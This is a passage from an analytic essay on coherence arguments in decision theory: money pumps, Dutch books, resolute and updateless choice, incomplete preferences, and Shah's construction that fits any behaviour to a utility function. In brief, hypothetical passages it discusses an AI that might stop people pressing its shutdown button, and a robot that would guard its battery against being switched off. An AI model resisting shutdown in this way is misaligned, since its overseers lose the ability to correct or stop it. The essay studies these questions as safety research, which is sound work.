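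- Its preferences stay the same throughout. It knows which offers are coming and takes its own later choices into account.
- It judges each choice only by what it can still reach from there. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability: options that the agent has already passed make no difference to what is rational now.
- Knowingly paying for something that one could have kept for free is irrational.
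- If preferences would force an agent into such a payment in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the bad one is.

The last premise answers the common complaint that scheming waiters are rare. Gustafsson thinks nobody should count as rational merely because she has been lucky enough not to meet one.

The first premise matters most to what coherent preferences involve. A customer who enjoyed sending the waiter back and forth would be paying for something she wanted. Or she might distinguish an ordinary mushroom slice from one she paid for when she could have had it free, in which case the trades would never bring her back to where she started. The same kind of redescription reconciled the Allais choices with the axioms. Gustafsson limits it by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. To apply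 that rule, we need a view about which differences a rational agent may care about, so a money-pump argument starts from a narrower idea of an outcome than the theorem does.

The argument works with goods other than money, as long as the agent wants them. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange. However many apples an orange is worth to her, she has lost three apples, which leaves her worse off if she wants apples but better off if she wants to get rid of them.

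Yudkowsky describes the penalty for incoherence as following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available plan never does worse and sometimes does better. This is a little too broad. Suppose someone offers you an endless series of dollars, one at a time. You may stop at any point and keep what you have, but if you never stop, you must give it all back and pay a fee. Wherever you plan to stop, stopping one offer later would earn you more, and never stopping is worse than refusing the first dollar. So every plan is dominated, even if your preferences are perfectly coherent. Gustafsson concludes that missing a sure gain can't be the mark of irrationality in such cases. The mark is instead letting an exploiter take something for nothing, which an agent with foresight can still avoid.

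### Keeping to a plan

The best-known way to avoid these losses is resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in a 1990 book. A resolute agent makes a plan and carries it out, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. The pizza customer could decide at the start to refuse all three offers. When the third one comes, she turns down the pineapple, although she prefers it to mushroom, and leaves with her slice and her penny. In the same way, the chooser with the switch could decide to leave it at B whatever the coin does, which lets her keep her Allais preferences without losing anything.

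This amounts to rejecting decision-tree separability. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and will get C if a coin lands heads. On tails it can choose between A and B. By separability it chooses A on tails, because C is no longer possible and has no bearing on the choice. If its plans before the toss agree with its choices afterwards, it must prefer the plan "C on heads, A on tails" to "C on heads, B on tails", which is what independence requires. An agent that violates independence therefore has to give up either separability or the agreement between plans and choices. If it gives up the agreement, it is the agent that pays to lock the switch, but it can avoid a sure loss by giving up separability instead.

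*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) compares the axiom to Euclid's fifth postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove and then found they could drop. It claims that an agent can give up independence without becoming irrational or exploitable. The claim about exploitation is correct for agents that can keep to their plans, but not for an agent that foresees its own choices and cannot bind itself.

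Gustafsson thinks resolute choice loses its appeal once we explain how it works. If the customer still prefers pineapple when the waiter offers it, then by refusing she chooses against her own preference at that moment. She made the plan to save a penny, but the penny is no longer at stake by the third offer, so she gains nothing by sticking to the plan. If making the plan changed her preferences, she escaped the pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do. If the plan made her unable to accept, she had a way to bind herself that was not among her options in the original problem.

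She might also care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Her outcomes then include whether she kept to the plan, and her preferences over those outcomes may contain no cycle. Gustafsson answers that such a preference is irrational, because merely having made a plan gives her no reason to follow it. He also thinks it irrational to mind being money-pumped as such, since the chance to keep the penny is by then a sunk cost. He acknowledges that these judgments go beyond a purely formal decision theory.

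His first three replies are strong, but the last is much easier to resist. Plenty of people value being the sort of person who sticks to their decisions, and it's hard to see why this is less rational than valuing pineapple. This is a process preference, which the axioms don't forbid. An argument that excludes it assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes, so it can't show that coherence alone makes the agent do so.

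### Choosing a policy once

Updateless decision theory, proposed in 2009, raises a related difficulty. An updateless agent chooses a policy, meaning a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation, rather than choosing act by act. It picks the policy that looks best given its original beliefs and then follows it. The usual illustration is counterfactual mugging. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing tails, whereas an agent that considers only what it can still get refuses.

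Such an agent violates separability by design, since the right act on tails depends on what would have happened on heads. Money pumps also don't work against it, because they require a choice at one time to conflict with a choice at another, and an updateless agent makes only one choice, of a policy. It may still rank policies by expected utility, as the usual formulations assume, but the money pump argument gives it no reason to.

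This does not vindicate the Allais chooser. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent gets on heads depends on a prediction of what it would do on tails, so the two branches are connected. No predictor connects the branches in the switch case, so someone could accept separability there and reject it for the mugging. Salamon similarly says in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* that updateless decision theory suits a world where an agent's way of thinking can affect events directly, for example because somebody scans its brain, while a rival theory suits a world where its thoughts matter only through its acts.

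Salamon suggests that an economy may be an example of something that does well without independence, an idea she credits to Scott Garrabrant. People who care a great deal about some event spend money preparing for it. If the event doesn't happen, they are left with less money and influence, so what the economy as a whole then pursues depends on the event having once been possible. Economies nevertheless tend to become more powerful over time. Salamon calls this only a maybe, because she knows of no mathematical account of how an economy would protect itself from thieves or invaders.

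### Odds that add up to 1.2

A Dutch book targets the probabilities themselves, which were taken for granted in the pumps so far. Suppose a bettor gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and also gives no rain a probability of 0.6. He then thinks $0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. He buys both for $1.20. Exactly one will pay, so he gets $1 back and loses $0.20 whatever the weather.

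If his two probabilities had added up to 0.8, the trick would have worked in reverse. Someone would have bought both tickets from him for $0.80, and he would have owed $1. He is safe as both buyer and seller only when the two prices add up to exactly $1.

Let p(E) be the price at which the agent will either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if E happens. The rules of probability require that no price be negative, that something certain have price 1, and that p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) if A and B can't both happen. By the Dutch-book theorem, if the agent's prices break any of these rules, some finite set of tickets, bought or sold at those prices, will lose the agent money in every possible case.

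The converse theorem holds that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of tickets can do this. The proof is short. When the agent buys a ticket on E, it gains 1 − p(E) if E happens and loses p(E) if it doesn't. Weighted by the agent's own probabilities, the result averages

p(E)(1 − p(E)) − (1 − p(E))p(E) = 0.

The same is true when it sells, so the total for any finite set of tickets also averages zero. If the total were a loss in every possible case, its average would be a loss too, so no finite set of tickets can guarantee a loss. The argument needs this converse because if everybody faced sure losses, obeying the rules of probability would not protect the bettor, and he would have no reason to change his odds.

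Similar sets of bets guarantee a loss to an agent whose odds break the rule for conditional probability. Yudkowsky gives an example with three tickets, restated here in terms of weather. The agent pays $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. It pays $0.70 for a ticket on thunder given rain, which pays $1 if there is both rain and thunder and is refunded if the day is dry. It sells a third ticket for $0.20, which pays $1 if there is both rain and thunder. Under the rule, the third ticket's price should be 0.6 × 0.7, or $0.42. The agent loses $0.40 if the day is dry and $0.10 if it rains, whether or not there is thunder.

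The theorem is about prices, and getting from prices to beliefs takes further premises. The agent must be willing to buy and sell at the same price, which bookmakers don't do. It must value each extra dollar equally over the range of the bets. It must also value two tickets together at the sum of what it would pay for each separately. Yudkowsky raises doubts about the first two premises himself, and adds that in real life, an offer to bet is a sign that the other person may know something you don't.

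Yudkowsky regards the Dutch book as shorthand for an argument that assumes only a preference for more apples over fewer. Suppose someone offers our bettor 0.9 apples if it rains and 0.9 apples if it doesn't, in exchange for one apple. He gives each outcome a probability of 0.6. If he multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results, he values the offer at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.08 apples, so he accepts and is sure to lose a tenth of an apple. This version does not need equal buying and selling prices. It does assume that he weights payoffs by some set of numbers and adds the results, and it shows only that those numbers should add up to one. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his demonstrations are not proofs. He refers the reader to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the claim that a sensible agent must use such weights at all.

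### The loss as a symptom

Because few people meet a bookmaker who knows all their probabilities and wishes them harm, many philosophers treat the loss as a sign of a fault that would exist anyway. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, says that if you see such a bookmaker coming, you can refuse to do business with him. Lewis thought that someone open to a Dutch book holds "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". Our bettor values the two tickets at a total of $1.20 when he considers them separately, but he values the pair at $1 because together they are certain to pay $1. Frank Ramsey seems to have had a similar point in mind in 1926. He first objected that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on how the options were presented, and only then mentioned the cunning bettor.

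Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, reads the story of Mr. S. similarly. On this reading, Davidson and his colleagues had already concluded that Mr. S.'s preferences were inconsistent and brought in the head of department to make the inconsistency obvious, so Mr. S. would be just as irrational if nobody ever asked him for a bribe.

If this is right, we should be able to find the fault without any trades. Gustafsson tried to in a 2013 paper. Suppose Mr. S. is offered all three posts at once and must pick one. Whichever he picks, he prefers another, so no choice satisfies him. Levy objects that this assumes Mr. S.'s preferences between pairs also settle what he prefers among three, and they may not. In an example by the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering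 to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would look cowardly. Given all three options, he can happily go to Rome. Piper objects that a single choice displays only a single ranking, so a cycle can appear only over several choices. That holds if a preference is just a pattern of choice, but if preferences are judgments, a person can have all three at once.

Treating the loss as a symptom answers the objection that the agent is unlikely to meet anyone who would exploit him, but the argument still needs premises. The bettor contradicts himself only if he has to value the pair of tickets at the sum of their separate values, and Mr. S. is left without an acceptable choice only if his choices between pairs commit him to something about the three. Both premises are plausible, and Lewis's diagnosis of the bettor is common sense when the stakes are a dollar, but neither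 premise is a truth of logic.

### Three results that people run together

Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work, defines a coherence theorem as one showing that an agent must be viewable as consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens". The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't fit this definition, because it involves no penalty. Yet writers on artificial intelligence often credit all these theorems with showing that anyone who does not maximize expected utility will needlessly give something up. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) collects passages that make this claim, including one from Yudkowsky's discussion of Allais. The table separates the three results.

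| | Representation theorem | Money pump | Dutch book |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | A ranking of lotteries that satisfies the four axioms, with the probabilities given | Fixed preferences over the goods traded and money, foresight, separability, and the irrationality of paying for what one could keep | Willingness to buy and sell bets at prices equal to one's probabilities, and to value a package at the sum of its parts |
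| What it concludes | Some utility function represents the ranking by expected utility | Preferences that break the axiom in question are irrational | Prices that break the rules of probability allow a sure loss, and prices that obey them do not |
| Theorem or argument | Theorem | Argument with contestable premises | Theorem about prices, with a contestable argument from there to rational belief |
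| What it constrains | Preferences over lotteries, and so utilities | Preferences, and so utilities | Probabilities |

In the discussion under *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Oliver Habryka complained that people imagine VNM rationality as a specific design for a mind. He wrote that the real check is roughly whether somebody can Dutch-book you. His complaint is fair, since the theorem doesn't specify how an agent reaches its choices, but the check he proposed is less reliable.

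Taken literally, the Dutch book argument tests whether an agent's probabilities are coherent, not whether its preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The pizza customer may have coherent probabilities for every event, so that no Dutch book exists against her, and still have intransitive preferences. Our bettor may rank every lottery with stated odds as the axioms require and still assign probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, since the theorem doesn't constrain his beliefs about the weather.

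Habryka probably meant exploitation in general, including money pumps. If so, the check works well for cyclic preferences, at least for an agent that judges each choice by the outcomes it can still reach. It misses a resolute or updateless agent with Allais preferences, which violates independence but loses nothing. It can also flag someone who satisfies the axioms. A person who prefers pineapple to mushroom on Monday and mushroom to pineapple on Tuesday may satisfy all of them on both days, but a waiter who knows this can charge her a penny each day to swap the same slice back and forth. Another commenter in that discussion said that satisfying the axioms may be necessary for making unexploitable decisions but isn't sufficient.

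It is too strong to call independence necessary for avoiding a sure loss, because the resolute agent can avoid one without it. There is more serious reason to doubt that completeness is necessary, because an agent with no preference between two things can often just keep the one it has.

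## An agent that leaves some options unranked: whether avoiding loss requires the axioms

Suppose a collector can have either a Fabergé egg (A) or her long-lost wedding album (B), and she has no preference between them. She still has no preference if the egg comes with a dollar, or if it costs her a dollar (A−), although she prefers A to A−. The example comes from *There are no coherence theorems*, where the philosopher Elliott Thornley calls her attitude a preferential gap, meaning that she regards neither the egg nor the album as at least as good as the other.

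This differs from indifference. She would be indifferent between two pots of ten dollars each, but adding a dollar to either would make her prefer that pot. Any improvement to one option ends indifference, while a gap remains after some improvements. The completeness axiom rules out such gaps but still allows indifference.

Gustafsson describes a similar case from the economist Robert Aumann. Someone prefers cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the gamble when coffee is unlikely. There may be no exact probability at which the preference switches, only a range in which the person can't say which they prefer. The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem uses that exact probability to assign a middle prize its utility, so without one it can't assign a utility to cocoa.

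The collector has to choose something, but her choice may not show what she prefers. If she tosses a coin and takes the album, she may have been indifferent or she may have had a gap in her preferences. To tell which, we would need to see whether an extra dollar changes what she does. We also can't defend gaps by saying that no mind could hold an opinion on every pair of options. Gustafsson answers that completeness requires only a method for comparing any two options, just as a calculator has a method for working out each sum without storing them all.

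### Trading the egg for the album and back

A dealer offers to swap the collector's egg for the album. If she accepts, he will offer the egg back for the album and a dollar. She has no preference against either trade, so she may accept both, which would leave her with her original egg and a dollar less. Gustafsson credits this money pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

This pump is weaker than the pizza pump because the collector's preferences don't require her to accept the dealer's offers. If she stops at the album, the dealer has only swapped one item for another, and may regret it. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and thinks it is an implausible way to exploit anyone.

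The simplest defence is to trade only for something strictly better, as the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has suggested. Thornley points out that this rule fails if the dealer offers the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album. The collector refuses the first trade and keeps her egg, when making both trades would have left her with the egg and a dollar.

Thornley proposes a different rule, under which an agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. When the collector swaps the egg for the album, she turns down A. The rule then forbids her to take A−, so she keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of her preferences, since she never preferred A− to the album.

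The rule never requires her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she takes her later choices into account. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could conflict with her preferences only if it forbade Y, as worse than X, while she preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X, and she would have foreseen this and chosen X.

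A commenter found a case where the rule needs amending. Suppose she turns down one lottery ticket for a better one, which then loses. Somebody then offers her a slightly inferior version of the ticket she turned down. The rule as stated would make her keep the worthless ticket. Thornley accepted the point and limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since she turned the option down.

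Unexpected trades are harder to deal with, but Thornley argues that they can also hurt an agent with complete preferences. Such an agent might give up A because it expects to choose between A+ and A− later, and then find that the choice is between A− and something even worse. The loss comes from a false belief, so it is no evidence against the agent's preferences. In the same discussion, though, Thornley says he has become less convinced that it is reasonable to assume agents know all their trades in advance when predicting how advanced AI will behave.

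### Petersen's rule for whole plans

Thornley's rule depends only on the options an agent has already turned down. Taken literally, it permits the collector to keep the plain egg even when two swaps would get her the egg and a dollar, because at the start she hasn't turned anything down. A rule that compares whole plans can close this gap in the defence. Sami Petersen proposes one, Dynamic Strong Maximality, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023).

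The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable at the moment of choice. It eliminates every plan whose result is worse than another's, and then any plan whose result it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. It may pick any remaining plan that was not already worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. In the dealer's original sequence, the collector can keep the egg, stop at the album, or go on to the egg less a dollar. She eliminates the last plan at the start because keeping the egg is better. Once she has the album, her present preferences no longer exclude that plan, but she still rejects it because of the comparison she made at the start.

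Petersen proves that an agent with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof doesn't need full transitivity, only that no circle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. The result also covers chance events. If the agent chooses the best-looking plan afresh at each step, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If the agent reasons backwards from its later choices, the result holds without that restriction, so it extends to some cases where a predictor responds to the agent's plans.

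These results are theorems, so they settle whether an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid such losses, but they don't show whether anyone will build or train an agent that follows the rule.

A commenter on Thornley's post objected that after enough trades the collector would behave like someone with complete preferences, because every option she turns down restricts what she may do later. Thornley partly agrees. After choosing the egg over the album, she must act as if she preferred the egg to a slightly worse album, but she can still lack a preference between the egg and the album itself. After a wide enough variety of decisions, she would have to act as if her preferences were complete, though he thinks this might take a very long time or never happen.

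Petersen calls this process trammelling and proves limits on it for cases where the agent discovers new choices over time and there are no chance events. The agent loses none of its freedom if the discoveries add no new options, and it always keeps some if they do. Suppose the options fall into separate groups, such as eggs with various sums of money and albums with various sums of money, and the agent can compare options only within a group. It can still pick arbitrarily among the best options of the different groups, however many choices it faces.

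For choices that the agent foresees, Petersen offers a conceptual argument instead of a proof. A hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay all along.

Wentworth objects that this merely moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Thornley hopes to use gaps in preferences to design an AI that has no preference about when people shut it down, and so has no reason to spend resources on preventing or causing a shutdown. Wentworth worries that if such an AI arbitrarily picked a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it might then stop people from pressing it.

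Petersen replies that an agent that picks B from A, A+ and B hasn't revealed a preference for B over A+, since it might pick A+ next time. He adds that Thornley's proposal contains further conditions to keep the AI from manipulating the button. The first reply is right about preferences, but it doesn't show that the agent will leave the button alone. Petersen's rule only protects the agent from loss, so the safety of the design depends on the further conditions.

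### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump fails, but he builds another that he thinks does force the agent to pay. Suppose the collector's gap is wide enough that even two dollars wouldn't settle her choice. She has the egg, and the dealer will make up to four offers, stopping when she accepts one:

1. She pays a dollar and keeps the egg.
2. She pays two dollars and keeps the egg.
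3. She swaps the egg for the album, free.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and pays a dollar.

She could refuse them all and keep the egg for nothing. To show that she must pay, Gustafsson first argues for a principle of precaution, using the simple pump. Accepting both trades there is irrational, because she pays for what she could have kept for free. He holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational step. Decision-tree separability rules out the second trade, because by then the free egg is no longer available and she doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar. So the mistake is the first trade. Since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she does later, the first trade is a mistake even if she would have stopped at the album. In general, she should not give up an item if that leaves her choosing between a slightly worse version of it and an alternative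 she doesn't prefer to that version.

Now she reasons backwards through the four offers. At the fourth, she might keep the egg or take the album less a dollar, so precaution requires her to take the album at the third, while it is free. At the second, she is therefore in effect choosing between the egg less two dollars and the album, and she might take either. So at the first, precaution requires her to pay one dollar rather than risk paying two.

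A collector who follows Thornley's rule can safely refuse the first offer. Once she has refused to pay one dollar for the egg, she won't later pay two, and once she has refused the free album, she won't later pay for it.

Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about separability, the principle that only the options still open should guide an agent's choice. Gustafsson accepts it, so he treats the free egg as a sunk cost by the second trade in the simple pump. Thornley replies that even if Gustafsson is right about what rationality requires, writers on AI need a different premise, because they want to predict what advanced agents will do. They must assume that such agents' choices will not depend on options the agents have already passed up, which is false of any agent that follows Thornley's rule.

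Thornley's argument is the stronger one on the question of losses. The resolute pizza customer had to refuse a topping she preferred when the waiter offered it, which made her policy look odd. The collector, by contrast, uses the past only to decide between options she leaves unranked. Gustafsson says that it would not be irrational to keep the album, so she can keep it every time and never lose a dollar. He still faults her for making the first trade, because it would have been a mistake if she had gone on to make the second. Even if that is a good reason to call her irrational, it doesn't mean she can be exploited.

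The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz questions another premise, that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational step. Suppose the collector is undecided between two complete rankings, one with the album above both versions of the egg and one with it below both. Each trade is an improvement on one of the rankings, but the two trades together leave her worse off on both. Gustafsson answers that if no single step were irrational, the irrationality of the whole sequence could never guide her away from completing it. But for an agent like the collector, a tie-breaking rule can provide that guidance without making either option irrational by itself.

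Gustafsson's money-pump argument against cyclic preferences doesn't assume completeness, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity do, so dropping completeness weakens them too. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but does not rank A against C. If offered A or C, she might take C, then pay a penny to trade up to B and another to reach A. If she foresees these trades, she takes A at once. A commenter pointed out that she would even pay a penny to take A at the start, to avoid paying two later, although without the later offers she might have been content with C. Thornley found this behaviour weird and was inclined to call it irrational, but she never ends up with something worse than another option she could have had.

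### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky's reply to Thornley relies on the complete class theorem, which concerns policies for acting on observations. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances.

For example, carrying an umbrella might have utility 4 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, while carrying nothing has utility 1 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. Carrying a newspaper to hold overhead has utility 2 either way. Tossing a coin to choose between the umbrella and nothing gives an expected utility of 2.5 in either weather, so it dominates the newspaper. If rain has probability p, the expected utility is 1 + 3p for carrying the umbrella and 4 − 3p for carrying nothing. At least one of these is always 2.5 or more, so no probability of rain makes the newspaper the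 best choice.

The example starts by assigning a number to every result, which the collector can't do. The usual proof treats each policy as a list of such numbers, one for each circumstance. A flat boundary separates the available policies from those that would dominate the chosen one, and the slope of that boundary gives the probabilities. Thornley points out that without completeness there are no single numbers to list, so the proof can't get started.

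Yudkowsky proposed using money pumps to supply the missing assumptions. He used a pump like the pizza customer's for cycles. If an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to pump it, and he expected the agent not to object. He argued that these pumps and the complete class theorem together give at least one coherence theorem. Thornley answered that the pump for cycles rules out only cycles, while transitivity requires more, and that an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow his rule and refuse the harmful swap.

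Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock, which can't be dominated because it wants nothing. He asked for an example of a powerful agent whose actual choices were incoherent but not dominated, and noted that passing up free money also counts as domination. Thornley replied that a rock can be represented as indifferent to everything, and so as having complete preferences. He offered instead an arbitrarily powerful agent with a preferential gap between B and both A and A−, but Yudkowsky still wanted to see what that agent would do.

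Another commenter suggested an agent that prefers one basket of fruit to another only if the first has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas, and more of one of them. If this agent follows Petersen's rule, it might swap three apples for three bananas, and it would then refuse to swap the bananas for two apples. If it had started with three bananas and had never been able to get three apples, it might have accepted the two apples. Suppose it pays a small fee for the first swap, in coins that it also values, and would pay the same fee for the two apples in the other case. Adding up fixed utilities for baskets and coins can't account for both choices, because three bananas would have to be worth more than three apples and less than two. Yet the agent never ends up with a combination of fruit and coins that is worse in every respect than another it could have had.

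### The word and the prediction

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a coherence theorem. Thornley defines coherence theorems as those stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. This definition excludes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, as Arbital's did. It also excludes the complete class theorem, because that theorem assumes completeness. Habryka called this a bad definition. He uses the term loosely for results showing that an agent that follows certain principles must have a certain property. He said that by Thornley's method, one could claim there are no voting impossibility theorems just because their assumptions don't always hold.

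Habryka's complaint about the title is fair, but it doesn't affect Thornley's argument. Thornley is happy for others to define "coherence theorem" broadly enough to include the theorems people cite, but he argues that those theorems don't support the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

The disagreement about real agents is harder to settle. Habryka finds completeness quite reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Others suggested a system for which a complete ranking would take too much computation, or one that learns its values from people and ends up with the same gaps in its preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Thornley and Petersen in arguing that expected utility theory is unnecessary for rational agency, and proposes tool-like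 systems whose preferences are only locally coherent. Thornley grants that a search for the most powerful possible agent could well produce something close to an expected-utility maximizer. He mainly denies that the threat of money pumps would turn a powerful agent with incomplete preferences into one.

An agent can be unexploitable without satisfying the axioms. To show that an unexploitable agent must satisfy them, we also have to assume that it ranks every pair of options, or that it ignores options it has already turned down. An agent can be capable and careful without doing either.

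We also have to say what the agent's preferences are about. One commenter objected that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, so if an agent's choices fit some utility function, nothing else matters. Thornley replied that coherence arguments would then predict nothing. An agent that pays to trade ice-cream flavours in a circle has a reason to stop if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades.

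## A robot that only twitches: what happens when whole histories count as outcomes

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes describes a restaurant customer who pays to swap pizzas in a circle because he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. He has no preferences about pizza, and he thinks a few cents a round is a low price for the entertainment. Someone watching couldn't tell him apart from the victim of the money pump, who pays for the same swaps.

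The man's preferences can satisfy all four axioms if the outcomes are whole evenings at the restaurant, but not if they are only slices and sums of money. He plans ahead under either description. He will bring plenty of pennies, and if the waiter seems about to quit, he has a reason to leave a tip. Byrnes classifies this preference as not being about future states, because it is about what happens during the trades. But the waiter's next trip to the kitchen is a result that the man predicts and brings about, so he is outcome-directed in the sense used here.

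AI Impacts gives a more ordinary case. A traveller pays an airline to fly her away and bring her back, and ends up at home with less money. If the airline claimed to have money-pumped her, she wouldn't worry, because she cared about the trip.

### Home instead of Rome

Philosophers debated redescription long before anyone applied it to AI. In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers home to Rome and Rome to the mountains, but he prefers the mountains to home because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. These preferences form a cycle if staying at home is a single outcome. But Maurice can distinguish staying at home when the alternative was Rome from staying at home when the alternative was the mountains, which removes the cycle. He then ranks home instead of Rome first, followed by Rome, the mountains, and home instead of the mountains.

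With this repair, transitivity requires Maurice to prefer "home instead of Rome" to "home instead of the mountains". But nobody can offer him that choice, because if both options are staying at home, he is turning down neither Rome nor the mountains. His choices therefore can't show whether he has this preference.

Without some limit on how finely we distinguish outcomes, anyone's cyclic preferences could be redescribed as coherent. The pizza customer could claim that onion instead of pineapple is a different outcome from onion instead of mushroom. Broome proposes that we distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice meets this condition if cowardice is a reason to care which trip he turned down. If the pizza customer has no comparable reason, rationality requires her to be indifferent between the two onion slices, so they count as one outcome and her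 preferences are cyclic again.

Like Gustafsson's test for when two outcomes are the same, Broome's rule relies on a view of what a rational person may care about. Byrnes's customer probably satisfies the rule, since enjoying a waiter's exhaustion is unkind but not obviously irrational. The rule is less useful for predicting what a machine will do, because a machine might treat two outcomes differently even without a good reason.

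Dreier pointed out that behaviour alone can never prove anyone's preferences intransitive. Someone who picks X over Y, then Y over Z, then Z over X has chosen at three different times, and the Y she turned down need not be the same option as the Y she later took. Dreier's solution is to ask her whether she saw a difference. This works for people who can answer and do so honestly.

### A utility function for any behaviour

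Rohin Shah's argument of 2018 takes redescription as far as it will go. Suppose we know an agent's policy. For any history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

We then add up U over all the steps of the run. An agent that follows the policy for T steps scores T, the highest possible score, and an agent that departs from it at any step scores less. So the policy maximizes this total, whatever the policy is.

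Suppose a robot runs for three steps, and its policy is to twitch, hold still and twitch again. Each complete history scores one point for every action that matches this policy, so the robot's own history scores 3, three twitches score 2, and holding still throughout scores 1. If we treat these scores as utilities, we can rank any lottery over histories by its average score. Any ranking by expected utility satisfies the four axioms, so the robot fits a coherent set of preferences.

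Shah's examples include a robot that twitches constantly, an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with A, and an agent with a policy that assigns a randomly chosen action to each history. None of them seems to have a goal, and there is no obvious way to exploit them, since it's hard to say what would count as a loss for any of them.

AI Impacts makes the simpler argument that any record of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent might rank that history above all others. Shah's construction is stronger because its utility function also covers what the agent would have done if it had observed something else. The agent needs no beliefs about what it will observe, because the policy scores T whether rain is likely or unlikely. A robot can therefore be a perfect expected-utility maximizer in this sense while knowing nothing about the world.

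If the robot acts at random, we can count the output of its random number generator as something it observes, and the construction works as before. If we don't, a utility function can only represent the robot as indifferent among the actions it might take, and can't account for how often it takes each one.

### The robot at the edge of the table

The construction can fail when a run can end early. Suppose the twitching robot stands at the edge of a table. If it twitches now, it falls off and the run ends with a score of 1. If it holds still for one step, somebody will move it to safety, and it can then twitch twice more, for a score of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The function therefore scores holding still higher, even though it was meant to describe a robot that always twitches.

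A co-author of an earlier paper that used the same construction pointed this out, and Shah agreed that he had been assuming that runs don't end early. We can fix this by making any departure from the policy forfeit all later utility. Holding still at the edge then scores 0 and twitching scores 1. A simpler version gives a complete history utility 1 if every action in it matches the policy, and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a plan is then the probability that it never departs from the policy, which is 1 for the policy itself.

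This repair also distinguishes the twitching robot from one that wants to twitch. Suppose a second robot's utility is the number of times it will twitch in its life. It would hold still at the edge of the table, and it would have a reason to guard its battery and stop people from switching it off. One commenter worried that a twitching robot might be dangerous for this reason. The first robot does none of these things. Even a brilliant planner maximizing the repaired function would simply twitch, because interrupting the twitching to guard the battery would score 0.

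Shah's robot doesn't plan. He suggests thinking of it as motor controls connected to a random number generator. If it breaks down, we can always find a utility function that assigns the highest utility to breaking down at exactly that moment. Another commenter calls this a "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. So the twitching robot satisfies the axioms if outcomes are histories that include its own actions, but it isn't outcome-directed.

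Someone might object that such a robot is stupid, whereas the debate is about highly intelligent machines. Shah replies that part of an agent could predict the future very accurately without affecting what the agent does. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent. But if that is why we expect intelligent machines to have goals, the expectation depends on facts about the people who build machines, which we can't derive from the theorem.

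He also asks us to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. If the argument for danger is sound, it should presumably work there too. But most of the axioms concern probabilities, so in that world they require little more than transitivity, and it would be very strange if an AI were dangerous merely because its preferences were transitive.

Shah suggests treating the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs to compare. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough to describe them, and if the agent also satisfies the other axioms, ten numbers are enough to describe its choices between all lotteries. When the outcomes are whole histories, this advantage can disappear. To write down Shah's function, we have to write down the policy, so the description of the utilities is no shorter than a description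 of the behaviour.

### A model for agents that already have goals

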